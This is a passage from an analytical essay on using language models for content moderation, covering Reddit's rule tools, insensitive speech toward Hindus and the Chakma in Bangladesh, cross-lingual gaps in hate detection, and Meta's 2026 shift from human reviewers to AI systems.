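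The data mostly support this second interpretation, but the models fail in more cases than it would predict. Their best score on undisputed human decisions was 0.61, lower than we would expect if disagreement were the main limit. They also did badly on cases involving bots where no moderator had objected. Bots may act on information that isn't in the comment, such as how many users have reported it, so a low score can result from missing information as well as from disagreement.

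Two other results suggest that the models had room to improve. Kim and colleagues' classifiers reached an F1 score of about 0.8 on decisions from other forums, which would have been impossible if moderators had decided almost at random. Precedents brought Jev's answers closer to the moderators' decisions, even though the moderators were no more consistent than before. A direct test would be to have a second moderator from the same forum judge a random sample of comments, seeing the thread but not the first decision, and then compare how often the second moderator and the model each agree with the first decision. None of these studies did this.

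Reddit is already using language models to enforce forum rules. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the company has tested a tool in more than 700 forums that judges whether a comment matches the intent of a rule. Moderators choose whether the tool removes suspected violations or flags them for review, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Scott's newsletter article *Reddit mods* quotes a moderator who found that the tool could enforce only two of their forum's eight rules. A Reddit vice-president conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator.

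The evidence from *PluRule* suggests that a forum would be wiser to start with its civility rule than with its rule against low-effort comments, and to have the model flag comments before letting it remove any. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Reddit has introduced a training queue in which new moderators practise on real examples from their forum, with explanations from experienced colleagues. A forum could use the same examples to test the model.

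## Insensitive speech about minorities in Bangladesh

Reddit's volunteer moderators leave a record of what their communities object to. Minorities on platforms such as Facebook usually have no such record, because the moderators come from outside their communities. If a moderator dismisses a report, the platform even records the post as acceptable.

In *Mod-Guide*, a 2026 paper for the computing conference COMPASS, Das, Sultana and colleagues studied insensitive speech about minorities in Bangladesh, where most people are Bengali Muslims. They worked with Hindus, the country's largest religious minority, and the Chakma, its largest Indigenous ethnic minority. Most of the Indigenous participants came from the Chittagong Hill Tracts in the southeast.

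### Harm without hostile words

The researchers define insensitive speech as speech that disregards, misrepresents, trivialises or marginalises the culture, religion or outlook of an under-represented community without being openly hateful or profane. Often the speaker takes the majority's worldview for granted.

In one example, a Bengali user tells people who want the army out of the hills that "you don't even know that you don't know much". A Chakma reader takes this to mean that their experience doesn't matter, because they know that "the hills" are the Hill Tracts, where Indigenous people have lived with soldiers, displacement and the loss of ancestral land for decades. Someone unfamiliar with this history would see an ordinary political argument.

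A hate speech detector could correctly leave the post about the army unflagged. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, uses a typical definition of hate speech, which requires abuse aimed at a protected group or its members because they belong to it. The post names no group and contains little abuse.

It is also an opinion about where a country should station its troops. A platform that removed everything a minority found insensitive would forbid much religious and political argument. Das and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their tool writes feedback for the author of a post. Only one of its five prompts asks for a decision on whether the post should stay up.

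### 132 posts and five kinds of moderator

Eleven Hindus and eleven Chakma contributed examples of insensitive speech in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups over a month in late 2024. The researchers asked for posts that members of the majority had dismissed as harmless, or that platforms had left up after a report. They collected 53 examples about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma. Contributors explained what was wrong with the posts, drawing on scripture, resolutions on Indigenous rights and their own lives.

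The researchers then asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether such posts could come across as hateful, hurtful or culturally insensitive. Each of the five prompts gave it a different role: teacher, mediator, judge, representative of Bangladesh's broader values or protector of minorities. GPT-4 answered once from its own knowledge and once with retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that a program first searched the contributors' examples and explanations for relevant passages and gave them to the model with the question.

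Without the contributors' explanations, GPT-4 judged that the post about the army was not hate speech, hurtful or culturally insensitive. With the explanations, it answered that the post could seem dismissive or condescending to people who want the army to withdraw, and it suggested a version that invited those people to talk. An expert from the Chakma community found the second answer more accurate.

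Added knowledge did not always help the model identify the worst part of a post. One user mocked people who were going to temples to guard Hindu idols, said that Islamic faith did not require this, and offered to help if any idols needed breaking. Contributors explained what idols mean in Hindu worship, and one quoted the Hindu teacher Swami Vivekananda on why most believers need an image. With this material, GPT-4 in the role of mediator generated a response that called the post disrespectful to idol worship and recommended mutual respect. The response did not mention the offer to break idols, perhaps because the explanations steered the model towards theology. That offer is the most dangerous part of the post, because Hindus in Bangladesh were attacked during a religious festival in 2021, and an ordinary rule against threats might cover it.

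Another post called Indigenous people "upojati", literally "sub-nation", a term many of them find offensive. GPT-4 flagged the term and recommended a word meaning "Indigenous". But it missed a sexual obscenity about Indigenous women in the same post, both with and without the explanations. Das and colleagues suspect that this was because GPT-4 lacked the accompanying image or tends to overlook Indigenous women. The spelling may also have contributed, since the post shortened the Bengali obscenity to three Roman letters.

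These examples are more informative than the study's statistics. The researchers found a highly statistically significant difference between answers with and without the explanations, but this only means that the wording changed. They do not report how many of the 132 posts GPT-4 recognised as insensitive. Two experts, one from each community, reviewed answers about ten posts. Fifteen people, three of whom had taken part in earlier stages of the study, chose the most useful of the five moderators' answers. Their choices varied with ethnicity but not detectably with religion.

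The test posts also came from the same collection that the program searched, so GPT-4 could receive a contributor's explanation of the same post it was judging. Someone had found every test post insensitive, so a model that labeled everything insensitive would have looked perfect. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can use a community's explanation of a post, but little evidence that it can apply the same knowledge to a new one.

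### Why the models lack this knowledge

Bengali has hundreds of millions of speakers, but *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) lists it among the languages with far less good digital text than English. Much of the web text in such languages is machine-translated or covers few topics. Labelled examples are scarcer still, because producing them requires hiring and training native speakers. Companies have little reason to pay for better public data, since their competitors can use it too.

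Models partly make up for missing text by drawing on English. In Nicholas and Bhatia's example, a model may never see the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" together, but it can connect them if it has linked each to its English equivalent. This works only when the two languages share an association. English speakers associate doves with peace, but the Basque word for "dove" is often a homophobic insult. A model that relies on the English association could let the insult through.

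More Bengali text would not necessarily help the Chakma, because the majority writes most of it. If most Bengali writers treat "upojati" as a neutral word, more of their text would mainly give a model more neutral uses to learn from. Das and colleagues borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical injustice" for the disadvantage of people whose society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience.

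Labels from native speakers can have the same flaw. A Bengali Muslim in Dhaka natively speaks the language people use to argue about the Chittagong Hill Tracts, but is an outsider to Chakma life.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Tests from 2026 suggest that the models' general comprehension is now fairly consistent across languages. Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, had five models answer the same questions about the same articles, changing only the language of the article. The answers' average overlap with a reference answer was 0.456 for English, 0.395 for Portuguese and about 0.38 across 16 other languages, most of them with fewer resources. Most of the drop came from leaving English, and only a little more came from moving to a language with less text.

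Fluent answers can hide the remaining gap in accuracy between languages. In Beibitkhan's *Left Behind* (2026), eight models were 14 to 17 percentage points less accurate in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but their answers still read smoothly. A moderator who can't check the facts should not assume that a model has understood a post because its explanation in Bengali is well written.

The gap is much larger for hate that contains no slurs or insults. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by researchers at a safety company and a university, tested two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a safety model that reportedly covers 119 languages. The ranking score below is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a harmless lookalike, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures for native speakers are on an equivalent scale.

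| Language | Ranking, small model | Ranking, larger model | Native speakers | Implicit hate missed by larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 9% |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 9% |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Hindi in Roman letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 77% |

The larger model did much better in nine of the eleven languages tested but hardly improved in Arabic and not at all in romanised Hindi, so the gap between languages grew. A third model, PolyGuard, was trained on both languages but ranked sentences in them no better. A company can therefore truthfully say that its system covers a language even if the system can't recognise implicit hate in it. Meta, for example, claims to cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online. A shortage of text can't fully explain the poor results, since Arabic has far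 more text than most languages. All three models were built to screen requests to chatbots, however, and might do better at that task.

The most useful evidence for Bengali comes from smaller models trained on labelled posts. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) found that a Llama model trained on Bengali posts had an F1 score of 79 on a Bengali test. Training on Urdu posts alone gave the same score, and combining Bengali with Urdu and Hindi raised it to 83, but combining all 14 languages in the study lowered it to 66. Training on related languages is evidently a good way to make up for missing labels. However, it worked best for slurs and open religious hostility, and the Urdu-trained model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali-trained one recognised.

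Even a model trained on Bengali can struggle outside the datasets used to develop it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues report that BanglaBERT's F1 score fell from 91% on standard datasets to 75% on about 200 new social media posts, and to 63% on the implicit hate among them. The model performed worse when emojis were removed, because they often conveyed the sarcasm. The sample is small and BanglaBERT is an older kind of model, so these figures are weak evidence of what today's largest models could do.

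GPT-5.1, a recent large model, did badly on a much bigger test. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in eight languages and four countries. GPT-5.1 caught a high share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many more harmless ones. The detection systems in the study were especially weak in non-European languages, but they did worse in English than in several other European languages, so the amount of text available in a language again did not by itself determine how well they did.

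Part of the difficulty is that only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. In a million such tweets, a detector that caught 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would produce 2,610 correct flags and about 9,970 false ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that trained classifiers were still useful for deciding what people should read first, since about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Insensitive speech would probably rank much lower, because it lacks the words that raise a score.

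None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on insensitive speech in Bengali. The evidence on implicit hate and the models' poor estimates of how norms differ between countries give little reason to expect good results without help.

### Retrieving background from the web

Park, Jeong and colleagues built *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) to give moderators the background they lack when they judge posts from a culture they don't know. They tested the system on Korean comments with moderators from Indonesia and Germany, who read English translations.

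Without help, two such people got only 56% of 16 comments right. Both marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive, but the Korean annotators had found it acceptable. Koreans use the phrase "pro-Japanese collaborators" for people who served the Japanese colonial government, and they widely condemn those people.

The system first uses GPT-4o to pick out phrases in a comment that need explaining, search the web and write a neutral note about them that leaves out whether the comment is offensive. Three copies of GPT-4o then use the note to judge whether it is. If all three agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, three human moderators read the comment and the same note, and the majority decides.

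| Who decided | Comments | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models, unanimously | 143 | 112 | 78% |
| The human moderators, after the models disagreed | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Whole system | 171 | 133 | 78% |

GPT-4o alone averaged 71%. People had to read only 28 of the 171 comments, which is 83.6% less work than reading them all.

Park and colleagues stress that people did much better than GPT-4o on the hard cases, scoring 75% against its 43%. But 43% was the score of the worst of the three copies. On the 28 disputed comments, the copies gave 12, 16 and 17 correct answers, or 45 in total. Because the copies split on a yes-or-no question each time, either one or two of them were right about each comment, so a total of 45 means that two were right on 17 comments. A majority vote of the copies would therefore have scored 17 out of 28, only four fewer than the people.

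If that vote had replaced the human moderators, the whole system would have judged 129 comments correctly, or 75%. The moderators therefore contributed about two of the seven percentage points gained over GPT-4o alone. The notes probably account for most of the rest.

### Whether an outsider would judge better

The person who reviews a Chakma complaint is often a contractor from another country, or a Bengali speaker who shares the assumptions that the complaint is about. A model with the right background knowledge may therefore be the best judge available, although most criticism of AI moderation assumes that a person would understand the post.

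A small experiment by Park and colleagues supports this. On 12 comments chosen for their cultural content, the notes raised the accuracy of three outsiders from 22% to 61%, and that of GPT-4o from 67% to 92%. Even without the notes, GPT-4o did slightly better than the outsiders did with them. The outsiders could answer "I don't know", which helps explain why they first scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They also judged the same comments twice, so some of their improvement may come from seeing the comments again.

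The comparison with insiders is less clear. Korean annotators averaged 89% accuracy on the full dataset, against 73% for the individual outsiders on the 28 disputed comments. But the comments in the full dataset were easier on average, and the Korean annotators' own votes helped decide which answers counted as correct.

The argument for the model is weaker in Bangladesh than in Korea. Koreans have written a great deal online about their politics, history and television, which a web search can find, but a search in Bengali about the hills may mostly return the majority's account. A model that presents this account as neutral background could be more confidently wrong than one with no background. The explanations that Das and colleagues collected would be a better source, and 22 volunteers produced them in a month. They would need to be revised regularly and to allow for disagreement. The Hindu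 expert pointed out that some schools of Hinduism also reject idols, so even a sympathetic note can misrepresent part of the community.

The other weakness is that nobody checks the models' answers when they agree. The models all gave the same wrong answer on 31 Korean comments, including 14 on which all three Korean annotators had agreed. Wisniak recommends that models sort the simpler cases and leave final decisions to people, but models can't reliably identify the simple cases. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post about the army and expressed no doubt. Human moderators who see only disputed posts would never find a mistake like that, but a few Chakma reviewers could if they checked a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

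## Meta's move to moderation by language models in 2026

The largest study described so far covered a few million decisions, while Meta applies its rules to billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2026, Meta began giving language models much of the review work that people had done. Meta reports that the models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but some of its employees report that the models miss nuance, especially outside English. Both could be right, because Meta's figures are averages and the models could still do worse in some languages.

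### The March announcement

On 19 March, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that Meta has paid moderators from firms such as Accenture.

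Meta said the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, "far beyond" its earlier coverage of about 80 languages. It also said they can adapt to cultural nuance, including in niche subcultures, and to slang, emoji meanings and code words that change quickly or differ by region.

The two language figures don't show how much coverage grew, because one counts people and the other counts languages. Even the co-chairs of the Oversight Board confused them. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the systems work in "98% of the languages spoken by people online", a much stronger claim than Meta's. Meta's figure counts people, so it could be true even if the systems didn't cover most of the world's small languages.

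The early test results were mostly about fraud. Each day the systems stopped 5,000 attempts to steal login details that review teams had missed, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. None of the results concerned hate speech or harassment. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a companion page from Meta, gives one example of detecting nuance, in which a system identified a fake website for a sporting goods shop from the real logo, the unusually low prices and a suspicious address. Detecting such sites is useful, but it doesn't require knowledge of any community's norms.

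According to the companion page, before Meta lets a system make real decisions, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The system must meet accuracy benchmarks, which the page doesn't specify. The experienced reviewers' decisions therefore serve as the gold labels. If they would dismiss a Chakma user's complaint about a post, a model that also dismisses it is counted as correct.

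Under Meta's plan, its staff would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as the final ruling when someone appeals against losing an account.

### Twice the violations, 60% fewer mistakes

The most impressive result was for adult sexual solicitation, where the systems caught twice as many violations as Meta's review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. If both judged the same posts, the teams caught at most half of the violations.

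Meta doesn't say whether the error rate is per removal or per post reviewed, but the gain is large either way. Suppose the teams catch 100 cases of solicitation a day and remove 25 harmless posts, so 20% of their removals are wrong. If a system catches 200 cases and only 8% of its removals are wrong, it removes about 17 harmless posts.

But norms matter for this policy too. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry (2026) mention the repeated misclassification of LGBTQ+ content as adult or explicit material. Meta first removed the Instagram post of reclaimed Arabic words after someone reported it for sexual solicitation. The 60% reduction is an overall figure, so queer users can't tell from it whether their own posts benefit too.

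### Half of human review by June

In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Both figures refer to tasks, but the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% to staff.

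The effect on speech depends on which tasks the models take over. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, shows which tasks were already mostly automated before the change. It covers posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Policy area | Posts removed | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
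| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Sexual solicitation and explicit language | 0.6 million | 78% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All areas | 23.8 million | 81% |

Meta's older automated systems made 81% of removals overall but only 11% under the policy that covers threats like "watch your back tonight". People did most of the work on bullying and threats, where the relationship between speaker and target matters most. If those areas are due for 90% automation, moderation will change much more for the football club than for sellers of fake handbags.

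heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Such decisions are a rich source of hard cases, but they also contain the reviewers' mistakes, such as the final ruling on the post of reclaimed Arabic words.

The Financial Times also reported that the shift would save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality instead. One insider told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Insiders also considered Meta's performance measures inadequate, which Meta denies.

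### What the 13% and the 10% measure

As evidence of quality, Meta said its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its policies and find 10% more actual violations. These figures cover much more of moderation than the result for sexual solicitation, but they are harder to interpret.

Both figures are relative. A 13% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. Finding 10% more violations could mean catching 55 out of 100 instead of 50, or 88 instead of 80. If people and models judged the same posts, the people must have missed at least 9% of the violations, because 10% more than 91 out of 100 would be over 100. The figures don't show anything else about how well either performed.

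In its statements, Meta also doesn't give the number of posts, their languages, the policies they fell under or the model it tested. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave the same figures, 13% and 10%, as the results of its "latest tests".

The contrast with sexual solicitation suggests that the gains are uneven. Suppose that the models make 60% fewer mistakes in some policy areas, and that these areas account for a share *w* of all human mistakes. If the overall reduction is 13%, the reduction in the other areas is

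(0.13 − 0.6*w*) / (1 − *w*).

The reduction elsewhere is about 8% if *w* is 10% and about 1% if *w* is 20%. If *w* is above 22%, the models do worse than people in the remaining areas. The two results may come from tests that shouldn't be combined this way, so the calculation is only a reason to ask for figures on each policy.

Meta does publish one absolute measure of its enforcement, precision, which is the share of its actions that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that in late 2025 Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are compatible because the second counts mistakes as a share of all content, not only of the content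 Meta acted on. For example, a platform that removes 1,000 of its 100,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly, has a precision of 91% and has wrongly removed 0.09% of all posts.

The trend in precision favours Meta. Global Dating Insights reported that precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. But Meta was changing other parts of its enforcement at the same time, and a platform can also raise its precision by acting only on the clearest violations, as GPT-4o did in the harassment test described earlier.

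Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the affected posts, and that sometimes two people label each post and a third breaks ties. Meta combines samples from several languages into a global estimate, so it could also report the labels by language.

Some evidence also suggests that the models find more violations. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. However, part of the decline could come from a change in measurement, because Meta said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too and that its next reports would reflect this. A few months earlier, changes in how reviewers labelled samples had made the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appear to rise by a similar amount, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

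### How an average can hide a group

A 13% reduction in mistakes can leave a minority much worse off. Suppose that human reviewers misjudge 10% of posts in every community. A language model misjudges 8% of the posts written by the majority, who write 95% of all posts, and 22% of the posts written by a minority, who write the other 5%. The model's average error is

0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 22% = 8.7%,

which is 13% below the human rate. In a million posts, the model makes 19,000 fewer mistakes than people about the majority and 6,000 more about the minority.

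The smaller the group, the larger the share of its posts a model can misjudge without affecting the average error rate. If the minority wrote only 1% of posts, the model could misjudge 78% of them and still have an average error rate of 8.7%.

The same headline could also describe a system that mainly helps a minority. In the second case below, human reviewers misjudge 40% of the minority's posts because few of them know its language, while the model misjudges 10% of everyone's posts.

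| | Share of posts | Human error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: majority | 95% | 10% | 8% |
| Case 1: minority | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| Case 1: average | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |
| Case 2: majority | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Case 2: minority | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Case 2: average | 100% | 11.5% | 10% |

The average falls by 13% in both cases, but the minority should want its human reviewers back only in the first.

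Earlier results make both cases plausible. A safety model missed far more implicit hate in Arabic than in English, while GPT-4o judged Korean comments better than outsiders did. Meta's users probably include groups in both positions.

### The leaked figure on Arabic

Meta's older algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to company documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen and cited by York and McSherry.

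This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the algorithms deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. It can hardly mean that they deleted 77% of all nonviolent posts in Arabic, since few posts would have been left.

Facebook's public figures from those years gave a different impression. The Middle East Institute noted that the company claimed to detect 94.5% of hate speech before anyone reported it, without publishing rates for individual languages. That figure also didn't measure how much of all hate speech the company removed, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this "proactive rate" as a share of the violating content that the company acted on. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the platform removes 200, having found 189 of them before anyone reported them, the proactive rate is 94.5% even though 800 messages are still up.

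The 77% figure describes past moderation, so it doesn't show how well language models judge Arabic. They may avoid some of the earlier mistakes. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* describes translation errors that turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands, but adds that moderation tools have improved significantly in the past few years. York and McSherry, however, write that researchers in the region still report excessive removals, and that the ways to get a removal corrected have almost collapsed.

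### The Oversight Board's hopes and worries

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, responded to the March announcement within days. On 1 October it opened a study of moderation by language models, which it describes in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

The Board hopes that language models will wrongly remove fewer posts and give users better explanations. Better explanations are a realistic hope, since a model can write down a reason for every decision. The models could also find violations on a scale that neither classifiers nor people can reach, and improve moderation in languages with little training data. They could spare reviewers from looking at some of the most disturbing material on the internet.

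The Board worries that language models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They can also be biased, or invent things that are not in a post. The Board doubts whether they can adapt fast enough in a crisis, when a mistake about a threat or a plea for help could lead to deaths. It is also uneasy that models in effect decide what people may say without being designed around human rights. It wants regular audits and independent oversight during the transition.

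CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit organisation that works against online antisemitism, sent the Board an example of coded language. An AI-generated video on Instagram shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the caption "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A keyword filter would miss the post, and blocking the emoji would mostly remove harmless posts. A model that can process the picture and caption together has a much better chance of detecting the antisemitism. A post with only the emoji is harder to judge, because the model would need both the code's meaning and the context of the conversation.

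The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to see whether the gains are evenly spread. In March its co-chairs urged Meta to show the public how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". On its companion page, Meta promised to share successes and challenges as the rollout continued.

### Reports from users and employees

At the end of October, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described people in Germany who had lost their accounts without learning why. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, runs a podcast on queer and migrant life and a service that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. In May, Instagram suspended the accounts of both projects because Meta had taken down a Facebook account linked to them. When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, he got a message that Meta was reviewing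 his documents, although he had not submitted any.

Ann Austin, who founded an arts platform in Hamburg, paid for Meta's verified subscriptions only to get access to human support. She once reached a person, who could not help, and Meta later permanently disabled the platform's account. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as EU law requires. It did not answer when she asked whether a person is guaranteed to review an appeal, although in March it had listed appeals against disabled accounts as work for people.

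These cases are good evidence that Meta's appeals process is bad, but weak evidence about language models, because nobody outside Meta knows what kind of system suspended the accounts or whether it misread anything about queer or migrant life.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) summarises a Guardian report on concerns that Meta employees raised with the newspaper in November. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and the employees said that the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who called human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions". The employee added that even people who know someone at Meta now find it hard to reach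 anyone who can help with a complicated case.

Employees can see failures that outsiders can't, and their account agrees with what researchers have found about other models. But they are anonymous, they gave no error rates, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs to the systems they criticise. They may also notice the models' mistakes more than those the former reviewers made.

Meta cited its figures of 13% and 10% in reply, and said that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules. This answers the accusation of political bias better than the complaint about languages, because a company can apply the same rules to everyone and still misread posts in one language three times as often as posts in another.

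The Guardian's report also included figures from Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship of groups working on gender, health and justice. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month.

The organisation can't calculate an error rate from these documented cases without knowing how many accounts Meta reviewed and how many of the takedowns were wrong. The count also depends on how many people know where to report a takedown, and publicity may have increased that number. Some accounts may have broken the rules, and others may have been taken down because of organised false reports. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes a campaign against activists' accounts in Albania.

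The timing doesn't clearly suggest that language models caused the increase either. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the count for 2025, which included severe restrictions as well as removals, had already risen from 81 the year before. That rise came before Meta's March announcement, as did the first eleven weeks of 2026. Still, an increase this large among groups that often discuss sexuality and abortion is a good reason to examine how Meta's systems treat them.

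### Figures that would settle the dispute

Meta and its critics disagree about facts that Meta could measure. The most useful publication would compare people and models on the same posts, report absolute rather than relative error rates, and break the results down in several ways.

| Breakdown | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Language and dialect | Whether the models are worse than people outside English |
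| Policy area | Whether large gains on scams and solicitation hide losses on hate speech or bullying |
| Wrong removals and missed violations, separately | Whether a community loses its own speech, its protection from abuse, or both |
| The group that a post is about, with labels from its members | Whether errors fall on minorities who share the majority's language |
| Appeals, by language and by who decided them | Whether people still correct the models' mistakes |

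Language alone would not be enough, because a Chakma user and a Bengali user who insults the Chakma may write in the same language. Some labels would also have to come from the Chakma, not only Meta's usual reviewers.

Measuring wrong removals takes relatively few labels. If about 90% of removals are correct, a random sample of roughly 400 removed posts is enough to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points, 95% of the time, so 100 languages would take 40,000 labels. Missed violations take more labels to measure because they are rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as in the Twitter sample that Tonneau and colleagues studied, 10,000 random posts would contain only about 29 hateful ones. Meta could reduce the number of labels needed by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier flags as likely violations and correcting for this afterwards.

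Meta might reasonably object that publishing figures on missed violations in each language would show abusers where they are least likely to be caught. It could share those figures with auditors first and publish them after a delay. The same concern is a poor reason to withhold figures on wrong removals, since knowing that Meta deletes too many harmless posts in a language doesn't help anyone get away with abuse in it.

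European law already requires the largest platforms to break down indicators of their automated systems' accuracy by official EU language, but those languages don't include Arabic, Turkish or Bengali. If Meta's models beat its reviewers in these three languages by about as much as in English, the employees' claims about language would be wrong or out of date. If the models did better than the reviewers in English but worse in Arabic, the employees would be right, and Meta's 13% could still be accurate.

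## Whether predicting a community's judgement is enough

Suppose Meta published all these figures and they showed its models judging posts almost exactly as each community's members would. Critics could still object that the models don't understand the norms they predict, that they may identify a norm but base their decisions on something else, or that they have no authority to enforce those norms. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

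### Prediction and understanding

The argument that prediction falls short of understanding has three premises:

1. People learn their community's norms largely by taking part in its life. They act, others correct them, and they correct others.
2. A language model learns from text, which records only some of this.
3. Norms that are new, or that nobody bothers to write down, leave little text behind.

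If all three are true, a model will fail on new and unwritten norms however well it predicts familiar ones. This is a claim about performance, so researchers can test it without agreeing on what understanding is.

Accounts of human moral judgement usually support the first premise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists emotional evaluation, bodily experience, social learning and participation in normative practices among the capacities these accounts include. A newcomer to the football club who calls the wrong member an old bastard sees that member's face fall and probably won't do it again, but the group chat may contain no record of what the newcomer learned.

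In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that people, like models, act by completing learned patterns. A person in effect predicts what someone like them does in a situation like this, and then does it. In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, so she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she eats the banana. Under the theory, she can make either choice without calculating which brings the greater reward.

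The theory also covers unwritten norms. Explicit norms, which people can state, guide behaviour through memory and attention, much as a policy in a prompt guides a model. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, become part of the brain's networks through repeated experience, much as training changes a model's weights. This would explain why people enforce norms they can't justify. A moderator who judges a comment unacceptable but can't say why may be doing much the same thing as a model.

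Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue for the theory mainly because it explains familiar facts about norms with fewer assumptions than its rivals. That doesn't show that brains work this way. Even if they do, the argument from participation still holds in a weaker form. In the theory, other people's reactions keep reshaping a person's patterns, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed once a platform starts using it, so a norm that arises later can reach the model only through its prompt. Norms can also change fast. The paper cites an experiment in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25%. On this view, the model lacks recent experience more than it lacks understanding, and giving it recent decisions might partly make up for that.

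### Who objects, and how strongly

Leibo and colleagues define a norm by how a community sanctions behaviour, with sanctions ranging from a frown to a prison sentence. By this definition, a model that can identify a remark as rude but can't predict whether anyone would object to it misses much of the norm.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict these reactions. They collected 450 everyday norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work, and asked 871 people how observers would react and how they should react. The answers depended heavily on how well the observer knew the offender.

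| Observer | Confronts the offender | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 35% | 22% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 12.5% | 38% |
| Stranger | 8% | 60% |

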